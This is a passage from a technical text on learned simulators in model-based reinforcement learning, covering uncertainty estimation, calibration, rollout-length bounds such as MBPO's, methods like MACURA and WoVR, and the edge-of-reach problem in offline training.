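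In one experiment, researchers deliberately damaged a good simulator. It had a log-likelihood of 4.827 on held-out data, and planning with it earned a reward of 176 on Cart Pole, where expert runs scored above 179. A search program then adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward dropped to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same as before except around step 25.

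The experiment shows that such simulators can have a low loss even on held-out data from the planner's own runs, so unfamiliar recordings don't explain the result. It doesn't show how often such simulators arise by accident, because ordinary training doesn't search for bad controllers.

As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to an expert's trajectory, which helped the agent learn from smaller datasets. But training only on points very near the trajectory made control worse, because the controller sometimes strayed and the simulator hadn't been trained on how to get back. The method also requires an expert trajectory, which engineers usually don't have in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys many later attempts and still describes the best way to learn the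 simulator as unresolved.

One example is *DDP-WM* (2026), a simulator that concentrates on the parts of an image that move. On Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block, removing the module that updates the background raised the simulator's error over five steps from 361 to 427 wrong pixels, still fewer than a competing simulator's 524. The paper calls the errors with and without the module nearly identical, although the increase is 18%, yet it identifies the module as the key to successful planning.

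### Realistic video and the right video

Video simulators can also mislead because people naturally judge them by how they look. They can then overlook what *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) calls action fidelity, which means that changing the actions should produce the corresponding changes in how the robot touches objects and whether the task succeeds.

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared how good a video simulator's output looks with how much it helps an agent. In its tests, an agent proposes several plans, the simulator predicts the result of each, and the agent carries out the plan with the best predicted result. One task was to recognise a partly hidden object in a virtual building, where the agent could move to get a better view. An agent based on a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) succeeded in 50.3% of 551 episodes without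 a simulator, and in 55.4% to 64.8% with one.

The simulators with the most attractive images were not always the most useful. Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, reached 58.3% without further training. Training it on recorded actions and the resulting views raised this to 62.6%. SVD, which has about a ninth as many parameters, reached 61.0% after the same kind of training, more than Wan2.1 had reached without it.

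Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality. They measured visual quality with programs that imitate human taste, and controllability by how closely the predicted images matched the ones the agent actually saw, which is in effect a replay test scored on images. Their finding is therefore the narrower one that a predicted image's accuracy is a better guide than its visual appeal.

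The benefits were much less certain for handling objects. On four tasks with a robot arm, the best simulator raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%. With 50 episodes per task, the difference is four episodes out of 200, which could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact and the arm's movements are harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. But with a weaker starting policy, a simulator raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%, so the gain also depends on how much room the policy has to improve. All these tests ran in physics simulators.

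Other tests check the response to actions more directly. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026) generates one future from a clip's own actions and four from the actions of other clips, then checks whether the first is closest to the recording. A simulator that ignored actions would pass one time in five. *MiraBench* (2026) focuses on actions that should fail, because average scores can hide a simulator's tendency to show them succeeding. A policy can exploit this tendency during training.

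*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of scenes in which a tiny change reverses the outcome, such as a box that rests a few millimetres before or past the edge of a table. A good simulator must show the box staying in one scene and falling in the other. All 11 video simulators fell short on the test's 1,680 starting images, which came from 25 simulated and real tasks. The images contained the necessary information, since a vision-language model changed its answer near the true boundary between outcomes, and a program that measured the image came close to locating that boundary. A simulator can thus draw a convincing table and box but miss the difference that determines whether the box falls.

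Benchmarks increasingly include such tests, but many still treat a physics simulator's output as ground truth. *WorldOracle* (2026) instead compares predictions with real executions of the same actions, and *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) adds real robots to its simulated tests. A high benchmark rank is a reason for an engineer to try a simulator, but it can't replace a replay test on recordings from her own machine.

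### Estimating error without the true outcome

Most states in an imagined rollout have no recorded counterpart, so the engineer needs a sign of error that she can compute from the simulator itself. Suppose she has trained five probabilistic models. Each predicts how far a push will move the cup, as a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these into one variance:

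$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \sigma_i^2}_{\text{predicted variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the five means. The predicted variance estimates how random the outcome is, and the disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty. The table shows both as standard deviations in millimetres for four invented situations.

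| Situation | Five predicted movements | Each model's own spread | Disagreement | Combined | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the table, many recordings | 10.0, 10.4, 9.8, 10.2, 9.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | About 10 mm |
| Patchy damp surface, many recordings | 10.0, 10.4, 9.8, 10.2, 9.6 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 | Usually 0 to 20 mm |
| Fast shove, few recordings | 10, 18, 4, 12, 6 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 15 mm |
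| Overhanging cup, no recorded falls | 10.0, 10.4, 9.8, 10.2, 9.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | The cup falls |

The combined figures for the damp surface and the fast shove are almost the same, but more recordings would help only with the shove, unless the engineer also measures where the damp patches are. The figures for the overhanging cup are exactly the same as those for the safe cup in the middle of the table.

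An engineer can also measure the distance from an imagined state and action to the nearest recorded pair. This needs no second model, but distance isn't a reliable measure of error. A simulator may predict correctly in a part of the table where nobody recorded anything, because the surface is the same there. It may also wrongly predict that a cup one millimetre too far over the edge will stay up, because recorded cups very close to that position did.

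A learned error detector is a separate network that predicts when the simulator will be wrong. The engineer runs the simulator on recordings, notes where its predictions were wrong, and trains the detector to recognise similar cases. Training the detector takes much less compute than training five large video models. But it learns only from errors that someone could measure, so it too has to extrapolate to unfamiliar states.

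Some action sequences should end at the view they started from, so a simulator can be tested on them without a recording. *WorldCycle* (2026) sends a simulator along a path and back, or around a closed loop, and checks whether the final view matches the first. Repeating the loop shows how the error grows. A simulator that never changes the picture would also pass, so the engineer has to check that something moved. The test also requires actions that can be undone, such as moving a camera left and then right. Withdrawing a fingertip doesn't bring back a cup that it pushed.

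### Do the stated probabilities come true?

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a simulator gives a 20% chance of a fall for each of 500 pushes, about 100 of them should end in a fall. For a continuous quantity such as the cup's position, about 90% of the real outcomes should lie below the predicted 90th percentile.

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to check this on held-out transitions. For several levels $p_j$, the engineer counts the share $\hat p_j$ of real outcomes that fall below the predicted $p_j$ percentile. She plots the two against each other, and a calibrated simulator gives a straight diagonal line. The sum of squared gaps measures the miscalibration:

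$$\sum_j (\hat p_j - p_j)^2$$

Suppose that 25% of outcomes lie below the predicted 10th percentile, 50% below the 50th and 75% below the 90th. The sum of squared differences is $0.15^2 + 0 + 0.15^2 = 0.045$. Too many outcomes lie in the tails, so the simulator is overconfident. The engineer corrects this by relabelling the percentiles. The value that the simulator gives as the 90th percentile becomes the new 75th, because 75% of outcomes fall below it. Malik and colleagues fit a smooth function for this relabelling on transitions not used to train the simulator, and recommend testing the result on a third set.

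One experiment used a stock-ordering task with sales data for 100 supermarket products. Recalibrating the demand forecasts cut shortages from 5.4% to 2.8% of the units shipped, while waste rose from 1.0% to 2.2%. Combined waste and shortages fell from 20,506 to 16,793 units, or 18%, although the paper's text gives the figure as 14%. In simulated robot tasks, agents did at least as well with recalibrated simulators as without recalibration, and much better on HalfCheetah.

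Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If one push in twenty knocks the cup over, a simulator that gives every push a 5% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose a push. Malik and colleagues say forecasts should also be sharp, meaning that their probabilities are as close to 0 or 1 as the evidence allows. They also acknowledge that a badly calibrated simulator can still rank the actions correctly and so lead to good choices.

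Measured calibration also depends on which states the engineer averages over. Suppose a simulator's 90% ranges contain the truth for 92% of pushes in the middle of the table but only 20% near the edge. If 3% of the recorded pushes are near the edge, the simulator looks almost perfectly calibrated overall. She should check calibration separately for the edge, for contacts and for fast movements. A simulator that is calibrated for one step may also be miscalibrated over a long rollout, because the later steps start from imagined states.

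Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied calibration to video models in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*. They trained a detector that uses a video model's internal features to estimate, for each small patch of the compressed video, the probability that the model's error is below a chosen limit. The training score is best when these probabilities match how often the error is actually below the limit. All three versions of the detector had low calibration errors on held-out recordings of a robot arm. In the paper's examples, the detector highlights objects that appear from nowhere in the gripper.

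Confidence was much less closely related to actual error than these pictures suggest. The correlation was −0.373 for the version with one fixed error limit and −0.172 for the version that accepts any limit, where −1 would mean that confidence always falls as error rises. For the version that sorts errors into classes, the correlation was positive, and restricting the range of errors brought it only to −0.130. Calibration error can be low even when this correlation is weak. Most patches had small errors, so a detector can give roughly the right probability on average without identifying the bad patches well.

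Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 robot trajectories with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or attachments on the gripper. They report that the detector flagged the faulty regions and remained calibrated. They caution that the theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution, so success on these five kinds of change doesn't guarantee success on others.

### How well the estimates track true error

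Lu and colleagues tested common uncertainty estimates on rollouts that exploit the simulator, where the estimates matter most. They trained policies in learned simulators of two robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, without an uncertainty penalty, and picked the five policies whose returns the simulator overestimated most. They then loaded every imagined state and action into MuJoCo, which served as the real environment, and compared MuJoCo's next state with the learned simulator's prediction. An engineer with a real table could not do this, because she cannot set a cup moving at any speed from any position the simulator imagines.

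The table shows how well each estimate ranked predictions by their true error, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. "Other recordings" means data from policies whose behaviour was not in the simulator's training data.

| Estimate | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
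| Combined standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two models | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest spread predicted by any model | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The simple estimates were informative about the simulator's error, and the combined standard deviation ranked errors best. The last two estimates, which compare whole probability distributions, did poorly in most of these tests. For HalfCheetah, every estimate did worse on the exploiting policies than on other recordings, so a test on recordings alone would have overstated how well the estimates work. The estimates also predicted the size of the error less well than its rank, and the linear correlation for the combined standard deviation was between 0.52 and 0.64. Adding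 more models helped in some settings and hurt in others.

Lu and colleagues noticed that large errors often came in spikes, after which the rollout could return to states where the simulator predicted well. This is consistent with compounding error because they measured the new error in each prediction, taking the imagined state it started from as given. A rollout can remain far from the real trajectory even if every prediction after a spike is accurate.

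The estimates were also tested as detectors of such spikes. When spikes were defined as the worst 1% of steps, the combined standard deviation was higher on a spike than on an ordinary step in 93% of comparisons. But ordinary steps are 99 times as common, so only about a quarter of the flagged steps were spikes, averaged over possible thresholds.

The estimates were better at detecting large errors than states far from the data. Lu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a simulator may predict correctly in unfamiliar states, and a policy can learn from those predictions. But they also point to a known weakness of neural networks, which can map very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation. The models may then assign low uncertainty to an unfamiliar state because they fail to distinguish it from a familiar one.

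### When all five models agree and are wrong

If $y$ is the real outcome, the average squared error of the five models splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(\mu_i - y)^2 = (\bar\mu - y)^2 + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2$$

The right-hand term is the disagreement, which the engineer can compute. The other term is the error that the models share, which she can't compute without $y$. Suppose someone has waxed the tabletop since the recordings, so that the cup slides 20 millimetres instead of 10. For the first row of predictions in the earlier table, the average squared error is then 100.08, of which disagreement accounts for only 0.08. Training a hundred models in the same way would not reveal the shared error any better.

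Models can share errors because their training recordings lack an event, such as a fall, or a variable, such as the wax. The recordings may also be faulty. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* examined navigation data for which the generated view turned only 0.74 degrees per degree commanded when the researchers used the action data as released, and 0.97 degrees after they repaired them. Five models trained on the unrepaired data could agree closely on the wrong turn. Wang and colleagues call this kind of risk common-mode failure, an engineering term, and see it in systems whose predictor and evaluator share data and internal representations.

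Training a policy to avoid disagreement can make the problem worse. The exploiting policies in Lu and colleagues' tests were not penalized for disagreement. If an engineer subtracts disagreement from the reward, the errors the policy can still exploit are those that all the models share. The correlations in the table may therefore be too optimistic for such a policy.

An engineer can look for shared errors by withholding a whole kind of recording instead of a random sample. She might leave out every push within five centimetres of the edge, refit the five models and see whether they disagree about the withheld pushes. If they agree and are wrong, she has no reason to trust their agreement in other places without data. If they disagree, that is some evidence that they will also disagree in similar gaps, though not on a waxed table. If the withheld pushes include no falls, the test can't show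 whether the models would disagree about one.

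## Choosing how far to imagine

An engineer can't detect every error in an imagined rollout, but she can end the rollout before the errors build up. However, a short rollout covers less of the future. Suppose an old policy only pushed the cup around the middle of the table, and a new policy pushes it half a centimetre per step towards an edge 30 centimetres away. In five-step rollouts from recorded positions, the imagined cup moves 2.5 centimetres, so the new policy hardly ever practises near the edge. In 60-step rollouts the cup gets there, but by then errors have had 60 steps to build up, and few recordings cover that area.

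Short rollouts don't have to make a policy short-sighted, because many agents also learn a value function. This function, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. For each transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $a'$ is the policy's action in $s'$. Once the value function has learned that a cup at the very edge will soon fall, it lowers its estimates for the pushes that lead there, and then for the pushes before those. The estimates can therefore reflect an effective horizon of 100 steps even when each rollout lasts only one.

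### Many short rollouts from real states

MBPO, short for model-based policy optimization, relies on this combination. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, describe the procedure:

1. Fit an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks to all the real transitions collected so far. Each network predicts the next state and the reward.
2. Let the current policy take one action in the real environment and record the result.
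3. Pick 400 recorded states at random and run an imagined rollout of $k$ steps from each, with the current policy choosing the actions. At every step, a randomly chosen network makes the prediction.
4. Update the policy and the value function 20 to 40 times on the imagined transitions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times, then return to step 1.

With $k = 15$, every real step yields 6,000 imagined ones. Branching also means that the rollout length doesn't have to depend on the task length. Earlier methods often started every rollout at the beginning of the task, so they had to imagine 900 steps before the policy could train on the 901st. Researchers shortened the benchmark tasks to make this feasible. MBPO can instead start a rollout from a recorded state at step 900.

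### A bound that rejects the simulator

Janner and colleagues looked for a guarantee that improvement in the simulator carries over to the real environment. If a policy's real return is never more than $C$ below its imagined return, then raising the imagined return by more than $C$ raises the real one too. Their $C$ depends on two errors. The simulator's error $\varepsilon_m$ is the share of probability that it misplaces in one step, averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits. The policy difference $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest share of action probability by which the new policy departs from the data-collecting one in any state. With a highest reward of $r_{\max}$, rollouts that run to the end of the task give

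$$C = \frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_{\max} = 1$, $\varepsilon_m = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, this is 4,990. No return can exceed 100, so no policy could improve by that much.

For branched rollouts of $k$ steps, the bound becomes, after collecting terms,

$$C_k = 2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

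The term with $\gamma^k$ accounts for the starting states, which come from the old policy. It shrinks as rollouts get longer, because the new policy has more steps to reach its own states. The term with $k$ accounts for errors inside the rollout. Each extra step lowers the first term by $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and raises the second by $(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)/(1-\gamma)$. Since $\gamma^k$ is never above 1, the increase is always at least twice the decrease. The best rollout length is therefore zero, even with a perfect simulator.

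Janner and colleagues acknowledge this result and blame a pessimistic assumption about unfamiliar behaviour. Wherever the new policy acts differently from the old one, the bound allows the simulator to be completely wrong. To see how simulators really behave, they fitted one to a single policy's data, went on changing the policy, and measured the simulator's error on each new version. The error did rise as the policy changed, but it rose more slowly when the simulator had more data. They therefore replaced $\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi$ with $\varepsilon_{m'}$, the simulator's error under the new policy, which they propose to estimate from such measurements:

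$$C_k = 2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Another step now pays as long as $\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_{m'}$. Setting the two sides equal and using $-\ln\gamma \approx 1-\gamma$ gives the best length:

$$k^* \approx \frac{\ln(\varepsilon_\pi/\varepsilon_{m'})}{1-\gamma}$$

The table shows the result for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$.

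| Simulator error $\varepsilon_{m'}$ | Best rollout length $k^*$ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.05 | 69 |
| 0.09 | 11 |
| 0.10 or more | 0 |

The formula shows why some use of the simulator can be worthwhile, but an engineer shouldn't use it to set her rollout length. The best length it gives is very sensitive to the simulator's error on the new policy's states, which she would have to measure but has no recordings of yet. The guarantee is also too loose to be useful. In the second row, $C_k$ falls from 2,000 without a simulator to about 1,690 at 69 steps, but the return can't exceed 100. In a deterministic environment, where any error counts as a complete miss however small it is, $\varepsilon_{m'}$ can be 1 even for a nearly perfect simulator, and the best length is again zero.

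Fan and Ramadge raise this last objection because Janner and colleagues proved their bound for random environments but tested MBPO in MuJoCo, which is deterministic. Fan and Ramadge's bounds cover both kinds of environment, and in them the error always grows as the branched rollouts get longer. They count this in favour of their analysis. But their bounds include the whole difference between the old and new policies at every rollout length, so they don't reflect the benefit of a longer rollout reaching states the new policy would visit.

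Their bounds also favour a rollout length of zero, but Fan and Ramadge explain why that length shouldn't be used. The reward in a MuJoCo task is typically the robot's speed minus a penalty for large actions. With rollouts of length zero, the policy isn't trained on what its actions lead to, so it would learn to avoid the penalty by not moving. Longer rollouts let the policy improve more, a benefit the bounds don't measure.

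### Lengths that worked

In practice, Janner and colleagues used far fewer than 69 steps. Their best schedule for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, used one-step rollouts for the first 20,000 real steps, then lengthened them gradually to 15 steps by 100,000. For other robots, they either used one step throughout or lengthened the rollouts up to 25 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula would give 15 steps only if the simulator's error were 86% of the policy difference.

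MBPO learned much faster than methods without a simulator. One of these is soft actor-critic, the model-free method that MBPO uses to update its policy. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic did after 3 million. On Hopper, MBPO needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time experience. Janner and colleagues also ran soft actor-critic with as many updates per real step as MBPO but no imagined data. The extra updates sped up learning only slightly, so most of MBPO's gain came from the simulator.

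Most of the gain came from short rollouts, though. On Hopper, rollouts fixed at one step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, although Janner and colleagues considered the simulator accurate enough for them, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Even a one-step rollout can add new data, because the policy can try an action that nobody recorded in that state. One step is therefore a sensible baseline, and an engineer can lengthen the rollouts as long as the real results improve. The best length may be much greater, since other researchers have trained policies successfully on rollouts of 1,400 steps.

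Janner and colleagues also checked whether their Hopper policy exploited the simulator. They compared its returns in the simulator and in MuJoCo and found them highly correlated. Across all the tasks, the simulator tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate. They attribute this to the short rollouts, which give a policy fewer opportunities to rely on wrong predictions. But MBPO also refits its simulator after every 1,000 real steps, so fresh data may be part of the reason.

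### A horizon with a guarantee

An engineer can also choose a smaller $\gamma$, which shortens the effective horizon and gives less weight to errors in predicting distant rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how long the effective horizon can be before serious ranking reversals become possible, where one policy scores higher than another by more than $\varepsilon$ in the simulator but lower by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality.

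Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces for any state and action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No serious reversal is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The proof starts from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. For an effective horizon $h$, it limits the error in any policy's return to

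$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

In a serious reversal, the simulator's errors on the two policies add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one of them exceeds $\varepsilon$. If $B \le \varepsilon$, a serious reversal can't happen. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the formula.

With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A transition error of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. In the first case, $11 - 11/1.1 = 1$, which equals the tolerance. Planning about ten times as far ahead requires a transition error a hundred times smaller.

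For the robot with the cup, 11 steps last just over a second. A fall three seconds away would count for about 6% of its full penalty, so the engineer would avoid serious misrankings by largely ignoring the event she cares about. If she keeps $\gamma$ at 0.99, the simulator can misplace at most about 0.1% of the probability in its worst state, even if she tolerates reversals of ten points out of a possible 100.

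The guarantee is hard to use because it depends on that worst state. Suppose a simulator is perfect except that it keeps one overhanging cup upright when the real cup would certainly fall. Then $\delta$ is 1, and at a tolerance of 1 the safe horizon is two steps. The policies she is comparing may never put the cup there, but the formula doesn't account for this.

No tighter guarantee is possible from $\delta$ alone. The paper proves this with an example that can be applied to the cup. One action always leaves the cup standing, the other knocks it down with probability $\delta$, and the simulator swaps their outcomes. The reversal is then exactly as large as the theorem allows. Few simulators will be wrong in this worst-case way, so real reversals may be much smaller.

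The theorem agrees with a 2015 result by Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza and colleagues. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, they were the first to formalise how a shorter effective horizon keeps a planner from overfitting a simulator learned from scarce data. In the extreme case, $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, so no error in the predicted next state can change the choice of action.

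The safe horizon limits $\gamma$, not the rollout length. MBPO runs very short rollouts, but its value function still sums rewards over the full effective horizon, so 11-step rollouts don't satisfy the theorem if $\gamma$ is still 0.99.

### Stopping where the models disagree

A fixed rollout length treats every starting state alike. Rollouts in the middle of the table could safely run for 50 steps, while a rollout of a fast shove near the edge may become inaccurate at once. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao et al., 2019) chooses the planning horizon separately for each state. Its method learns to predict how much simulator error will accumulate from a state onwards, much as an agent learns to predict future reward, and plans less far ahead where the predicted error is larger.

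Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, do this for MBPO. Their method, MACURA, checks at every imagined step how much the ensemble disagrees, and ends the rollout once the disagreement passes a threshold $\kappa$. To measure disagreement, it compares the predicted distributions of every pair of models and averages the results. In the simplest case, two models predict normal distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and their disagreement is

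$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{8\sigma^2}$$

The measure therefore expresses the gap between two predictions relative to the randomness that the models predict. The table applies it to the four invented situations from the previous section and uses a threshold of 1, which is also invented.

| Situation | Average disagreement | Does the rollout continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the table, many recordings | 0.1 | Yes |
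| Patchy damp surface, many recordings | 0.001 | Yes |
| Fast shove, few recordings | 30 | No |
| Overhanging cup, no recorded falls | 0.1 | Yes |

MACURA would correctly continue the rollout on the damp surface and stop it after the fast shove, but it would wrongly continue it with the overhanging cup, where all the models share the same error.

Frauenknecht and colleagues support the method with a bound. Let $\Delta$ be the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces anywhere in the trusted region, and let $T$ be the last step before the real or the imagined rollout leaves that region. Up to then, the imagined return exceeds the real one by at most

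$$2 r_{\max}\,\Delta \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t (t+1)$$

For ten terms, a highest reward of 1 and $\Delta = 0.01$, this is at most 1.1. Errors outside the trusted region no longer affect the guarantee, whereas a single bad state anywhere ruins it for the safe horizon.

Applying the bound, however, requires knowing the simulator's true error and when the real rollout leaves the region. MACURA uses disagreement in place of the true error and checks only the imagined rollout. Frauenknecht and colleagues justify using disagreement by assuming that the networks can represent the real dynamics and that close agreement means accuracy. The overhanging cup violates the second assumption. There is also some reason to doubt the disagreement measure, because in Lu and colleagues' tests, estimates that compared whole distributions tracked the true error less closely than simpler ones. They didn't test MACURA's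 measure, but it evidently worked well enough for training, since Frauenknecht and colleagues report that MACURA needed substantially less real data and reached substantially better final performance than earlier MBPO-style methods on the MuJoCo tasks.

MACURA's rule checks each step separately, so it can miss slow drift. In the 40 slow pushes that left the imagined cup two centimetres short, the models might have agreed closely at every step. Such drift may do little harm when training a value function, because each imagined transition is a separate training example. A push that starts two centimetres from where the real cup would be is still a valid example if the simulator predicts correctly from there. Drift matters more when someone adds up the rewards over a whole rollout, or when it carries the cup into a state that can't exist.

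Infoprop, a method from *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tracks the error accumulated over the whole rollout and ends the rollout when it becomes too large. At each step, it also tries to separate the environment's randomness from epistemic uncertainty, so that less epistemic uncertainty enters the imagined data. Like MACURA, it relies on the ensemble's own estimate of its errors.

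### Starting near the critical moment

For a robot that works from camera images, success often depends on a few frames late in the task, such as those in which the gripper closes. A video simulator that starts at the beginning has to generate every frame before them, and its errors accumulate along the way. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the false successes that result. In one example, the simulator shows the robot grasping an object, but the same actions fail on the real robot. A separate network classifies the generated frames as success or failure, so the policy gets a reward for the imaginary grasp and learns to repeat it.

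WoVR starts some of its rollouts from key frames, which are recorded images from just before the policy typically fails. The simulator receives the episode's first frame and the four latest frames before that point, then generates the continuation. The policy can therefore try several ways of closing the gripper from the same real situation. The key frames for each task come from one fixed time step, which the researchers choose based on when the original policy tends to fail. The other rollouts start at the beginning of the episode, where the policy has to learn to approach the object.

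The first frame also stays in the simulator's input throughout every rollout. It is a real image and can't drift, so it helps keep the scene's layout stable. Removing it raised a measure of visual error over 512 generated frames from 0.091 to 0.133. Even with the first frame kept, the error over 512 frames was almost twice as high as over 128.

Jiang and colleagues tested WoVR on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, using policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into commands. One policy had learned from a single demonstration per task and succeeded in 40.5% of attempts. WoVR raised this to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains in a video simulator, reached 50.9%. Reinforcement learning directly on the same number of real trajectories (2,500 per group of tasks) reached 44.6%. For a policy that had learned from all the demonstrations, WoVR raised success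 from 88.1% to 96.0%.

The gains carried over to physical robots. On a Franka arm, successes across three tasks rose from 46 to 72 out of 90 attempts. On a less precise Piper arm, they rose from 14 to 26, though it still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

Key frames explain only a small part of this. When Jiang and colleagues removed them, success fell by 2.6 points on one group of LIBERO tasks and by 3.0 on another. The complete method had gained an average of 32.5 points over the original policy on these two groups. The reported rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 attempts per group, few enough that chance could produce differences of two or three points. Most of the gain must come from the rest of the method, which includes a more stable video simulator and a second round of simulator training on data from the improved policy. The physical trials don't test the effect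 of key frames separately.

Key frames also require recordings of the critical moment. If the robot has never brought a cup near the edge, an engineer has no real image of that moment to start from.

### The edge of reach

Stopping rollouts early can cause a failure even when the predictions are correct. Sims and colleagues (2024) describe this failure in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Existing offline methods failed when they replaced the learned simulator with the true dynamics, a change that should have helped.

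The cause is how the value function learns from short rollouts. Suppose every recording starts with the cup at position 0, each push moves it one centimetre, and rollouts last three steps. The imagined transitions go from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. Training corrects the value estimates for positions 0, 1 and 2, because transitions start there. No transition starts at position 3, so its estimate is never corrected, but training still uses it as part of the target for position 2.

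Say the true value at position 3 is 5, but the network happens to guess 50. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no rewards along the way, the estimates become:

| Position | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 50.0 (never corrected) |
| 2 | 4.5 | 45.0 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 40.5 |
| 0 | 3.6 | 36.5 |

Every predicted movement was correct, but the learned values are ten times too high, and the policy will push the cup towards position 3. The error can also grow, because a neural network tends to give similar answers for neighbouring positions. Raising the estimate at position 2 may therefore raise the one at position 3, which raises the next target for position 2.

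Among many edge states, some will get value estimates that are too high by chance, and the policy learns to reach those states. An agent with access to the real environment would go there, earn less than estimated and record transitions that start at the edge, but this never happens in offline training. Penalties for uncertain predictions can hide the problem, because uncertainty also tends to be high far from the recorded states. With the true dynamics, there is no uncertainty to penalise, and the overestimates remain.

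Sims and colleagues propose training several value functions and using their lowest estimate in the target. Where transitions start, the value functions learn from the same examples and largely agree, so taking the lowest changes little. At the edge they have no such examples, so their estimates are guesses and can differ widely. If five of them give 50, 8, −20, 31 and 2 for position 3, the target uses −20, and training doesn't steer the policy there.

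The remedy is conservative, so the policy may stop short of position 3 even if that is the best place for the cup. Longer rollouts would let training correct the value estimate there, and they would be the simpler solution if the simulator were perfect. But a learned simulator's prediction errors accumulate over a long rollout, so the engineer has to weigh them against the untrained value estimates at the end of a short one.

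## Keeping the policy away from unreliable predictions

MACURA ends an imagined rollout once its models disagree too much. This keeps doubtful predictions out of the training data, but it gives the policy no reason to avoid the states where they occur. This matters more in offline training, because the agent never visits those states to find out what really happens there.

Four methods published between 2020 and 2022 discourage the agent from relying on doubtful predictions. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the imagined reward. MOReL ends the rollout in a low-reward state when the prediction is too uncertain. COMBO lowers the estimated value of imagined actions, and RAMBO retrains the simulator to predict bad outcomes that are still consistent with the recorded data.

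### A price on uncertainty

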